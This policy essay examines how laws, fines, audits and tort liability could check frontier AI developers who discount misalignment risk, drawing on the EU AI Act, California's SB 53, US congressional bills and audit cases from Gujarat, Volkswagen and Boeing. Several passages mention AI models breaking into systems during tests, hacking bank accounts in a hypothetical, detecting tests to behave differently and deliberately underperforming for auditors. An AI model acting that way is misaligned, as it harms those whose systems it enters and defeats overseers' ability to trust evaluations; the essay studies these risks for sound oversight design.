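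A developer's belief in misalignment risk can still affect how it judges the results. The signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead with a release if the model meets them. It faces some outside pressure because it has to justify the criteria to the Commission's AI Office, whereas SB 53 does not require companies to justify theirs to anyone. But a developer that thinks a 30% rate of harmful behaviour in a hacking exercise is weak evidence about ordinary use could write criteria that allow that rate.

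Signing the Code is voluntary. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting to the rest. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

A company faces few direct consequences for refusing to sign the Code. It isn't fined for refusing, and the Act applies equally to Meta, which refused, and Google, which signed. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, whereas other companies have to show this some other way, and the Commission has said they can expect more requests for information. But a company that refuses can argue that Article 55 demands less than the Code does, for example that it doesn't require testing for loss of control in particular.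 The Commission could reject that argument, and the value of the testing duty against a developer that dismisses misalignment risk depends heavily on whether it would.

The Commission has unusually good tools for detecting violations, because it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If a company refuses either request, the Commission will know, so the chance of getting caught (q in the inequality's q × F term) is close to 1. The chance is much lower for a company that hands over the documents but tested its model half-heartedly.

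### Approval before release

The idea of licensing models is older than any of these laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models before political opinion turned against regulation and states and foreign governments began to converge on published frameworks instead. The idea returned in the United States in 2026, at first as a practice without a statutory basis.

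Trump administration officials spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security and trying to override state safety laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that they changed course in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, an executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to have federal agencies assess their models, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that month that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways round their safety guardrails.

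Developers do not formally need permission to release a model in the United States. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a licensing bill now before the Senate as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A voluntary scheme can work like a licence if companies expect trouble for ignoring it, and the export letter gave them reason to expect it.

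An arrangement of this kind depends on the views of a few officials rather than on what the developer thinks about misalignment. Those officials reversed their view within months, and they could do so again without a vote in Congress. The concerns that changed their minds were also mostly about people misusing a model to hack. An official with those concerns may clear a model that resists hackers without checking how it behaves when nobody has told it to do harm.

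Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would impose firmer requirements. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime and would let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also make developers liable for some of what their models do unasked. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release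 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said the bill is meant to ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". Maloy, the only Republican behind the draft, said companies would have to show that they have done their homework.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, gives the fullest account of how it would work, but describes the July 2026 version, which Trahan has since revised. Under that version, large developers would have to write and follow a framework that met minimum federal requirements. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether their precautions were good enough for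 a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act resembles an approval duty but starts from the opposite default. Under a licence, the developer can't release a model until it has persuaded the regulator. Under the Act, the developer can release the model unless the Secretary acts, and if the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Whoever has to produce the evidence tends to lose when it is thin, as it usually is for misalignment. A licence therefore makes the developer bear the consequences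 of uncertainty, while an emergency power leaves them to everyone else. People who think most warnings about misalignment are mistaken will see this as an argument for the emergency power, since a regulator that holds back every model it can't be sure about could hold back many useful ones.

The wording of the July version also lets a developer's beliefs affect what it reports. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally, but only if those risks are "foreseeable" and "material", as in SB 53. A company that considers loss of control impossible could therefore leave that risk out, at least until a court ruled that it should have foreseen the danger.

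Moving the decision to a regulator also makes it depend on the regulator's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a proposed blueprint for AI rules, notes that a pre-release approval requirement is binding only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. That agency is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. If CAISI fell behind, it would have to choose between delaying models it had no particular reason to fear and approving models it had barely examined. In the second case, government approval would rest on the developer's own tests.

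An approval requirement before release would also have missed the incidents that Anthropic found, because those happened during tests. The SAFE AI Act's requirement comes earlier, before a company starts using a model internally, and the July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict development itself. Even so, somebody has to run a dangerous model to learn that it is dangerous. The developer, or a government evaluator working in the developer's office, has to check that the test environment is cut off from the internet before anyone decides whether to approve the model.

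Unlike the others, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this power as broad enough to ban fully automated AI research. It addresses the case where a developer thinks it can fix misalignment later, because it would preserve some of the time in which fixes are still possible.

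Federal proposals also differ in whether they override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's federal testing programme as voluntary, and its three-year override as aimed at state laws on how companies develop models. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than no law because it would have overridden so much state law. The July FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

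Another clause of this kind in the July version made the Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary treatment, but it would also rule out some of the improvised pressure that the current clearance of releases depends on. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Hashim attributes this to the company's business interests. If that is right, a developer that believes in the risk may still want to keep release decisions for itself.

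### What the fines are worth

A developer that skips a precaution faces an expected fine of q × F, where q is the chance of being fined and F is the size of the fine. In the running example, the precaution is a set of safeguards costing $20 million. Suppose the law requires these safeguards and the developer has $40 billion in annual revenue.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which comes to $1.2 billion for this developer. The July FRONTIER Act would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

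| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance of paying it at which the safeguards are worth buying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, one violation | $1 million | Not worth buying even at 100% |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | Not worth buying even at 100% |
| FRONTIER Act (July version), one violation lasting 100 days | $100 million | 20% |
| EU AI Act, $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | About 1.7% |

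A California prosecutor would need to prove twenty separate violations, and win the maximum fine for each, before the fines matched the cost of the safeguards. The total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. The calculation also makes the state laws look stronger than they are, because it assumes they require the safeguards, when F is zero if the developer left them out of its plan.

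The maximum European fine is large enough to deter a developer that thinks it will almost certainly get away with skipping the safeguards. But the Commission has to keep a fine proportionate to the breach, and a company might reasonably guess that a first offence would cost it a twentieth of the maximum, or $60 million. A fine of that size would deter the developer only if it thought its chance of paying was at least one in three.

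Delaying a release usually costs more than safeguards do. If holding a model back for further tests would lose the developer $200 million in sales, the expected European fine would exceed that loss if the developer had more than about a 17% chance of paying the full amount. California's fines would total less than the loss for any plausible number of violations. State fines are therefore best suited to duties that cost much less than $1 million to meet, such as publishing a document or filing a report on time.

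Besides fining a developer, the Commission can order it to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. For a developer with large European sales, such an order may be a bigger threat than a fine of 3% of turnover, because it takes away the sales for which the company was willing to risk the fine. SB 53 does not give California this power.

The July FRONTIER Act would have set fines of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day. If the forbidden model brought in more than a tenth of that, its revenue would exceed the maximum fine. Trahan's version addressed this by making wilful violations a crime, since executives can't pass a criminal conviction on to shareholders as they can a fine.

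SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that falsely claims to test for loss of control therefore risks being exposed whenever an employee resigns. But these provisions punish developers for not doing what they say, so a developer that openly says it considers the danger negligible, and does the little it has promised, would not be penalized under them.

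### Who should write the plan

The main argument for leaving plans to developers is that regulators may not know which rules will work. AI changes quickly, and Ziosi describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may entrench ineffective rules, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A test the legislature wrote into law in 2024 would probably be useless on a model from late 2026. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can build on.

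This is a sensible way to learn from companies that are looking for misalignment. It works badly on a developer that dismisses the risk, which will produce little evidence about misalignment because it does little to investigate it. A government that verifies such a company's claims will find them accurate and learn almost nothing. Evidence will then be missing on the very question in dispute, and a legislature that waits for evidence before acting may take its absence as a sign that the risk is low.

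The concern about outdated rules is fair, but it is a better argument against writing test methods into statutes than against requiring tests. A statute can name the danger and let someone else update the methods. The EU did this by putting a short duty in the Act and the details in a Code. The July FRONTIER Act would have given a Commerce official 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and the power to write further rules afterwards. Developers could still add their own tests, and those most worried about misalignment would probably go well beyond the minimum.

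In the running example, a lawmaker needs much less confidence in the experts to require a test than to require safeguards. Requiring the safeguards outright took about a one-in-four chance that the experts were right. Suppose instead that a $2 million test could settle who was right, and that the developer had to buy the safeguards only if the experts were. When the experts are right, the safeguards bring a net gain of $60 million, so the test pays for itself if the lawmaker gives them a one-in-thirty chance of being right. No real test of misalignment is that decisive, and a weak one could mislead by finding nothing. Requiring a test still takes a good deal less confidence than requiring safeguards, so even a lawmaker who mostly agrees with Yann LeCun could justify it.

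The objection that legislation is too slow is harder to answer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. In June 2025, 18 months before December 2026, neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied to anyone.

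## Tests and audits when the developer does not want to find a problem

A developer can carry out every test the law requires and learn nothing. It can give two junior engineers a week to ask the model some obvious questions, then truthfully report that they found no problems. The report is informative only if the engineers would have found a problem had there been one.

### What a clean result shows

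Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new models have a serious fault, such as a willingness to sabotage their overseers' work, and a thorough test catches 90% of the faulty models with no false alarms. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 still have the fault, so passing the test lowers a model's chance of being faulty from 10% to about 1.1%.

Now suppose the testers put less effort into elicitation and catch a real fault only 20% of the time. They find 20 of the 100 faulty models and pass the other 980 models, 80 of which have the fault. A model that passes still has an 8.2% chance of having the fault, not much lower than the 10% chance without a test.

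If f is the chance of a fault before the test, and d is the chance that the test detects a real one, then the chance of a fault after a clean result is

f × (1 − d) / (1 − f × d)

When d is zero, this equals f, however long the test report is. If ten weak tests each independently had a 20% chance of catching the fault, all ten would miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), so together they would do about as well as one thorough test. But ten runs of the same questions will mostly miss the same faults.

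A developer can lower d, the chance that a test finds a problem that exists, without telling anyone to test less carefully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what outside testers may need: generous query limits, versions of the model without safety guardrails, permission to train the model further, access to its internal workings, computing power and enough time. The developer controls all of these. A tight deadline, or a test version with the filters left on, is enough to reduce a 90% chance of detection substantially.

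A developer may prefer a weak test because it costs less or because the developer fears what a thorough test would find. If finding a fault would delay a release and lose $200 million in sales, a developer that puts the chance of a fault at 10% expects to lose $18 million from a thorough test that catches 90% of faults, and $4 million from a weak test that catches 20%. A developer that puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 expects to lose only $18,000 from the thorough test, so it isn't afraid of the result. It skimps because it thinks thorough testing is wasted effort. If both developers report no faults, an outsider can't tell from the reports which developer wrote which.

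### Auditors in Gujarat

How much an outside audit helps depends a good deal on who hires the auditor. The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to change auditors' working terms (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured what the plant released into the air and water, and reported to the regulator. The regulator could revoke an auditor's certificate for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not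 taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, and ran through 2009 and 2010. The 240 control plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so a plant could not pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

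Towards the end, the researchers back-checked some of the control plants too, so they could compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys:

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 28.8% | About 5.4% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
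| Back-checkers' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of particle readings as over the limit, while the back-checkers found 59% over it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about four-fifths.

Much of the reform's effect came from changing the terms of the auditors' job rather than from attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked for plants in both groups, and these same firms reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them.

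Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system polluted less than the control plants by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty control plants accounted for part of the overall difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

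When audits were truthful, the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because they were the most likely to face a serious penalty. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. For readings less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

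The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. A companion report by the same team, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a second experiment that raised government inspections from about two a year to four. In preliminary results, this produced more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The team attributes this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and a sanction.

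A false report is harder to expose in AI than in Gujarat. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number, but two honest teams that test the same AI model may get different answers because one is more skilled. This is a reason to expect AI auditors to shade their results more than the Gujarat auditors did. On the other hand, a handful of AI auditors working in public view may have more reputation to lose than a small firm in Surat.

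### Volkswagen and Boeing

Even an honest auditor gets the wrong answer if the product behaves differently during the test. US regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a fixed driving pattern that every manufacturer knew in advance. Volkswagen's diesel engines had software that detected the test from signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. The software ran the emissions controls properly during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

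The official test never detected this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions during ordinary driving. They expected low emissions that Europe could learn from, but in 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a fix that didn't work. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not certify its next model year without an explanation.

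Volkswagen was caught through a test in ordinary driving, which the car did not detect as a test, and pressure from a regulator that could withhold something the company needed. Assigning the laboratory at random would not have helped, because the laboratory's measurements were correct. AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model could behave differently during tests, as the Volkswagens did, without anybody having programmed it to.

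The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX failed because the officials responsible for approving the aircraft did not fully understand its new flight-control software, MCAS. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing up too steeply. Boeing at first presented it as a mild system for rare conditions. In 2016 the company made it about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the agency agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

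Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Accident investigators, Seattle Times reporters and a House committee pieced together how the plane had been certified only after the crashes. The committee's September 2020 report described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

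A developer's superior knowledge helps a regulator only if the people who have it are free to pass on bad news. One reasonable argument for the FAA's delegation to Boeing was that Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft much better than the FAA's did. People make the same argument about AI developers, who also know their systems better than regulators do.

A similar gap could open if a developer changes an AI model after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter can make a finding out of date within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

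### Verifiers whom the developer hires

Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, outside testing of AI was voluntary and most testers had no more access than an ordinary user. Those with more access depended on the developer's goodwill to keep it. Developers negotiated the terms in confidential contracts and sometimes didn't disclose who the testers were.

A firmer proposal is to have licensed independent verification organisations audit developers. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, traces the idea to legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed that governments set safety outcomes and let licensed private regulators compete to secure them. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. A 2026 Connecticut law sets up a pilot with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help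 a company in court. According to Hashim and colleagues, both the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills in Congress rely on independent verification organisations.

Weil objects that the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that shops around will find the most lenient one. On this argument, the competition that is supposed to make private verifiers better than a government regulator makes them more lenient instead. Weil compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies issuing securities shopped for the agency that would give them the best credit rating.

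Defenders of developer-paid audits often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods at their manufacturers' expense and has kept its reputation for more than a century. Weil replies that buyers of a toaster are usually the people it might electrocute, so they insist on a mark they can trust. A customer who hires an AI agent to write code doesn't suffer when the agent breaks into another company's systems. Weil adds that fire insurers, who lost money when the laboratory made mistakes, backed it when it began in 1894. He would rather have insurers choose AI developers' auditors.

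Some proposals address this conflict by regulating the auditor's fee. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would stop developers from tying the fee to a favorable report, but an auditor paid in full for an unfavorable one may still expect to lose next year's contract. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues think such a rule is necessary but not sufficient. The White House's end-of-year deadline for developers to hire outside auditors also leaves the hiring to the developers.

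The other safeguard is that a government could revoke the licence of a verifier that graded too leniently. Weil doubts this would work, arguing that a government able to second-guess a verifier's technical judgements would hardly need verifiers.

This seems too pessimistic. Gujarat's regulator oversaw about 20,000 plants and could not have measured them all properly, but in the experiment only a fifth of the readings at the reformed plants had to be repeated, and people from engineering colleges did this rather than the regulator's own staff. Checking a sample of somebody's work takes much less expertise than doing all of it. Weil is right that it still takes some. A licensing office staffed entirely by lawyers would have trouble recognising a half-hearted test of a frontier model.

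### Evaluators whom the government sends

The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem of developers hiring their own verifiers by placing government evaluators inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal, citing as precedents the federal examiners who work inside large banks and nuclear power plants and the Pentagon staff stationed in contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. AI developers, by contrast, mostly see outside researchers only after something has gone wrong.

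Under this arrangement, the government chooses the evaluators and the developer can't dismiss them. The government could fund them through taxes or through compulsory fees on developers, like the fees that fund much of US bank and nuclear supervision. A compulsory fee doesn't create the conflict that Weil describes, because the developer has to pay it regardless of who the evaluators are or what they find. Evaluators on site can also see models that a company uses only internally, and they can ask why a test stopped early.

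But having evaluators on site doesn't guarantee that anybody acts on what they find. The Federal Reserve had a team supervising Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023. The Fed concluded in its own review the following month that supervisors had not fully grasped the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix the problems they did find quickly enough. The extra inspections in Gujarat suggest the same limitation. Evaluators inside an AI company would probably be most effective if their findings went directly to somebody with the power to stop a release.

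Somebody also has to check the evaluators. An agency's inspector general, Congress and the courts can do this, but they mostly do so after a failure. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for years may come to share their assumptions, and some will hope to work there later at a much higher salary. Rotating evaluators between companies and making them wait before taking a job with a developer would help, but the agency would lose some people who know the systems well.

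### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how far the auditor has to take the developer's word.

An audit at the first level lasts from a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor queries several versions of one system, can switch off some of its filters, and sees a limited number of internal documents, but takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not those that require sophisticated elicitation, and it can't detect deliberate concealment.

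A second-level audit takes months and costs about $1 million or more. Auditors get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs and records of how the company made its decisions. They interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests, look for models that deliberately underperform, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They can detect sloppiness and cherry-picked results. But they assume that the parts they did not examine resemble the parts they did, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

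At the third level, auditors stay for years, have full access to all models, and may examine anything in the company. The fourth adds tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several audit teams working independently of one another, to try to catch even a developer that is working hard to cheat. These two levels might cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was feasible yet, but that the third might become feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

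The proposals compare as follows, with the reformed audits in Gujarat for reference:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Access | Who checks the tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent verification organisation | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | Enough to audit risk management, on terms the law has to set | The government office that licenses it |
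| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through compulsory fees | On site, before internal or public use | Inspectors general, Congress, courts |
| Assurance level 1 | Usually the developer | Often the developer | Queries to one system, a few documents | Little beyond disclosure of conflicts |
| Assurance level 2 | Usually the developer | Often the developer | Some model internals, logs, staff interviews | An accreditation body |
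| Assurance level 3 | Not settled | Somebody other than the developer | Everything in the company | An oversight body that can inspect the audit |
| Assurance level 4 | Not settled, with government probably involved | Presumably somebody other than the developer | Everything, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Other audit teams, and probably government |
| Gujarat after the reform | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The same as before | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings |

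Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. This suits a developer that wants to find problems it might have overlooked in its models, but it works badly for an unwilling one, because a first-level audit relies on the developer's own account of what it has and what it did. The choice of level should therefore depend on how willing the developer is to find problems as well as on how dangerous its models are. Brundage and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they suggest higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

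Brundage and colleagues also seem to put their reforms in the wrong order for an unwilling developer. They firmly require funding from someone other than the developer only at the third level, along with access arrangements that nobody yet knows how to provide. But the Gujarat reform removed most of the false reports without changing the auditors' access, and a central pool to pay for first-level audits needs no new technology. At $600,000 an audit, auditing five frontier developers four times a year would cost $12 million, less than the safeguards in the running example. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors, including industry levies, and wanted progress by the end of 2026, but they don't recommend a particular model.

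Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI, which has perhaps a few hundred full-time specialists in a handful of organisations, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. An auditor that served five frontier developers equally and had no other clients would get 20% of its income from each. Other professions start to worry about an auditor's independence when one client supplies 10% or 15%.

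### Why anybody wants private verifiers

Supporters of private verification don't deny that hired auditors face a conflict of interest, but they think government is worse placed to do the work. As Weil summarises their case, private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, can change their tests without waiting for a new regulation, and lose business to better verifiers if their methods fall behind.

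Brundage and colleagues add that governments have trouble hiring and keeping specialists. An auditor that works for several developers can also carry what it learns at one to the others. And they think it unwise to give a single institution too much power over AI. A government that uses the most advanced models for defence and surveillance has interests of its own in what an evaluation finds. (Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already test AI models or could sell audits, which doesn't make them wrong but is worth knowing.)

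The argument that private testers are faster than government ones is strong, since a private team can replace an outdated test over a weekend. The argument that they have more expertise is weaker than it used to be. By Brundage and colleagues' own count, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has more than 100 technical staff, while METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, has between 21 and 50 employees. They also report that government testers in Britain and the United States found problems that developers then fixed before release.

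None of these advantages requires the developer to choose the verifier or pay it directly. A private team assigned by a public body and paid from a levy would know just as much about AI and could change its tests just as quickly. The developer could no longer shop for a lenient verifier. Hadfield's kind of competition would have to change, and the public body could, for example, give more work to the verifiers that performed best on back-checks.

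### Checking how hard the auditor looked

Independence removes one reason for auditors to overlook problems, but it doesn't motivate them to search thoroughly. An auditor paid a flat fee from a central pool earns the same for a careless test as for a thorough one. In Gujarat, the back-checks and bonuses dealt with this. AI audits need some equivalent, which requires measuring d, the chance that an auditor would have caught a real fault.

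The simplest check on an audit program is to have a second team repeat a random sample of audits without knowing the first team's results. If the second team finds a serious fault that the first missed, the first team should have to explain why. If neither team finds anything, the result is less informative, because both may have missed the same fault.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist David Rahman, which is to secretly change something that a monitor ought to notice and see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have researchers train a hidden fault into some models, then include those models among the ones it sends to auditors. The regulator would have some reason to trust the clean results of an auditor that found 18 of 20 planted faults, but not those of one that found only four. This method would expose an auditor that barely looked,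 but it isn't perfect, because planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, and auditors might learn to recognise the planted ones.

Auditors could also receive a bonus for each serious fault they find, much as software companies pay outsiders who report security holes. The bonus would give auditors a reason to want to find faults, which may be useful when the developer doesn't. It would also tempt them to exaggerate, but a second team can confirm a reported fault by reproducing it, while a finding of no faults can't be confirmed this way.

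All of this assumes that the developer gives the auditor access. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as in financial auditing. They also want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the inquiry when something looks odd, and keep their test questions secret from the developer. Under such rules, a developer that restricts a test can no longer expect a clean result from it, so it has a reason to allow the full test even if it is certain that the model has no fault.

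## Liability for harm

Tort law lets people sue those who injure them. Unlike an audit, it takes effect after the harm has happened, and it already covers AI developers without any new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells a model to make money and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. The victims could sue the developer for negligence if it had not taken reasonable care to prevent this.

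Damages compensate victims and are also meant to make developers treat other people's losses as their own, by raising s, the share of the harm that the developer pays for. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the developer, courts award its full cost, and the developer has enough money to pay. The developer also has to expect the harm, and a developer that dismisses misalignment risk largely doesn't.

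### Tracing the harm

People who lose money to a hacker may never learn that the hacker used an AI system, or which developer made it. When a model acts on its own, the best evidence may be in the developer's records. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching such records, and one had gone unnoticed for seven months. If a developer never searched its records, the people its models harmed would have little evidence.

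Victims who know which model hurt them still have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, they must show that the test would have led it to fix the model or hold it back. Gabriel Weil thinks this will be hard to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when the usual rules would have shut out a whole class of deserving victims, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos.

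The need for proof can also give reckless developers an advantage. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs that tie the model to an attack, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers anyone needs to run a copy) has no such logs. Ramakrishnan points out that this makes the riskier kind of release harder to sue over, although under negligence a jury can hold the decision to publish the weights against the developer.

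### What a court will award

Courts don't compensate every loss. Ramakrishnan considers a model that keeps getting into someone's database without damaging anything. The owner has to pay for an investigation and better defences, but tort law currently offers no compensation. Some of the companies affected by the PyPI attack may be in a similar position. In the AXRP interview, Weil said that American tort awards for a death leave out what the life was worth to the person who died, so they tend to be lower than the figures regulators use. When the harm is vast, judges sometimes limit liability because they think an enormous bill would be unfair.

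Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. Weil prefers strict liability, which the law already applies to some unusually dangerous activities. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from someone's dynamite, where the owner pays however careful he was. Weil argues that negligence can't cover a failure that nobody yet knows how to prevent, because a court could not name the precaution the developer should have taken.

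Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a court can find that releasing the model was itself careless, much as courts have found with drugs too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, and thinks a developer that did so would risk larger damages. Courts are also reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and may become more reluctant as powerful models become common.

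Ramakrishnan proposes a middle course for misaligned behaviour. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without any further evidence of carelessness. This would help victims who can't afford experts or can't find any without ties to the industry. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

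### When the developer cannot pay

A large enough catastrophe would leave any developer judgment-proof, unable to pay all it owed. Ramakrishnan gives an example of one with $5 billion in assets whose model might do $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three sets of precautions. The last two columns follow from Ramakrishnan's figures if the developer pays until it has nothing left:

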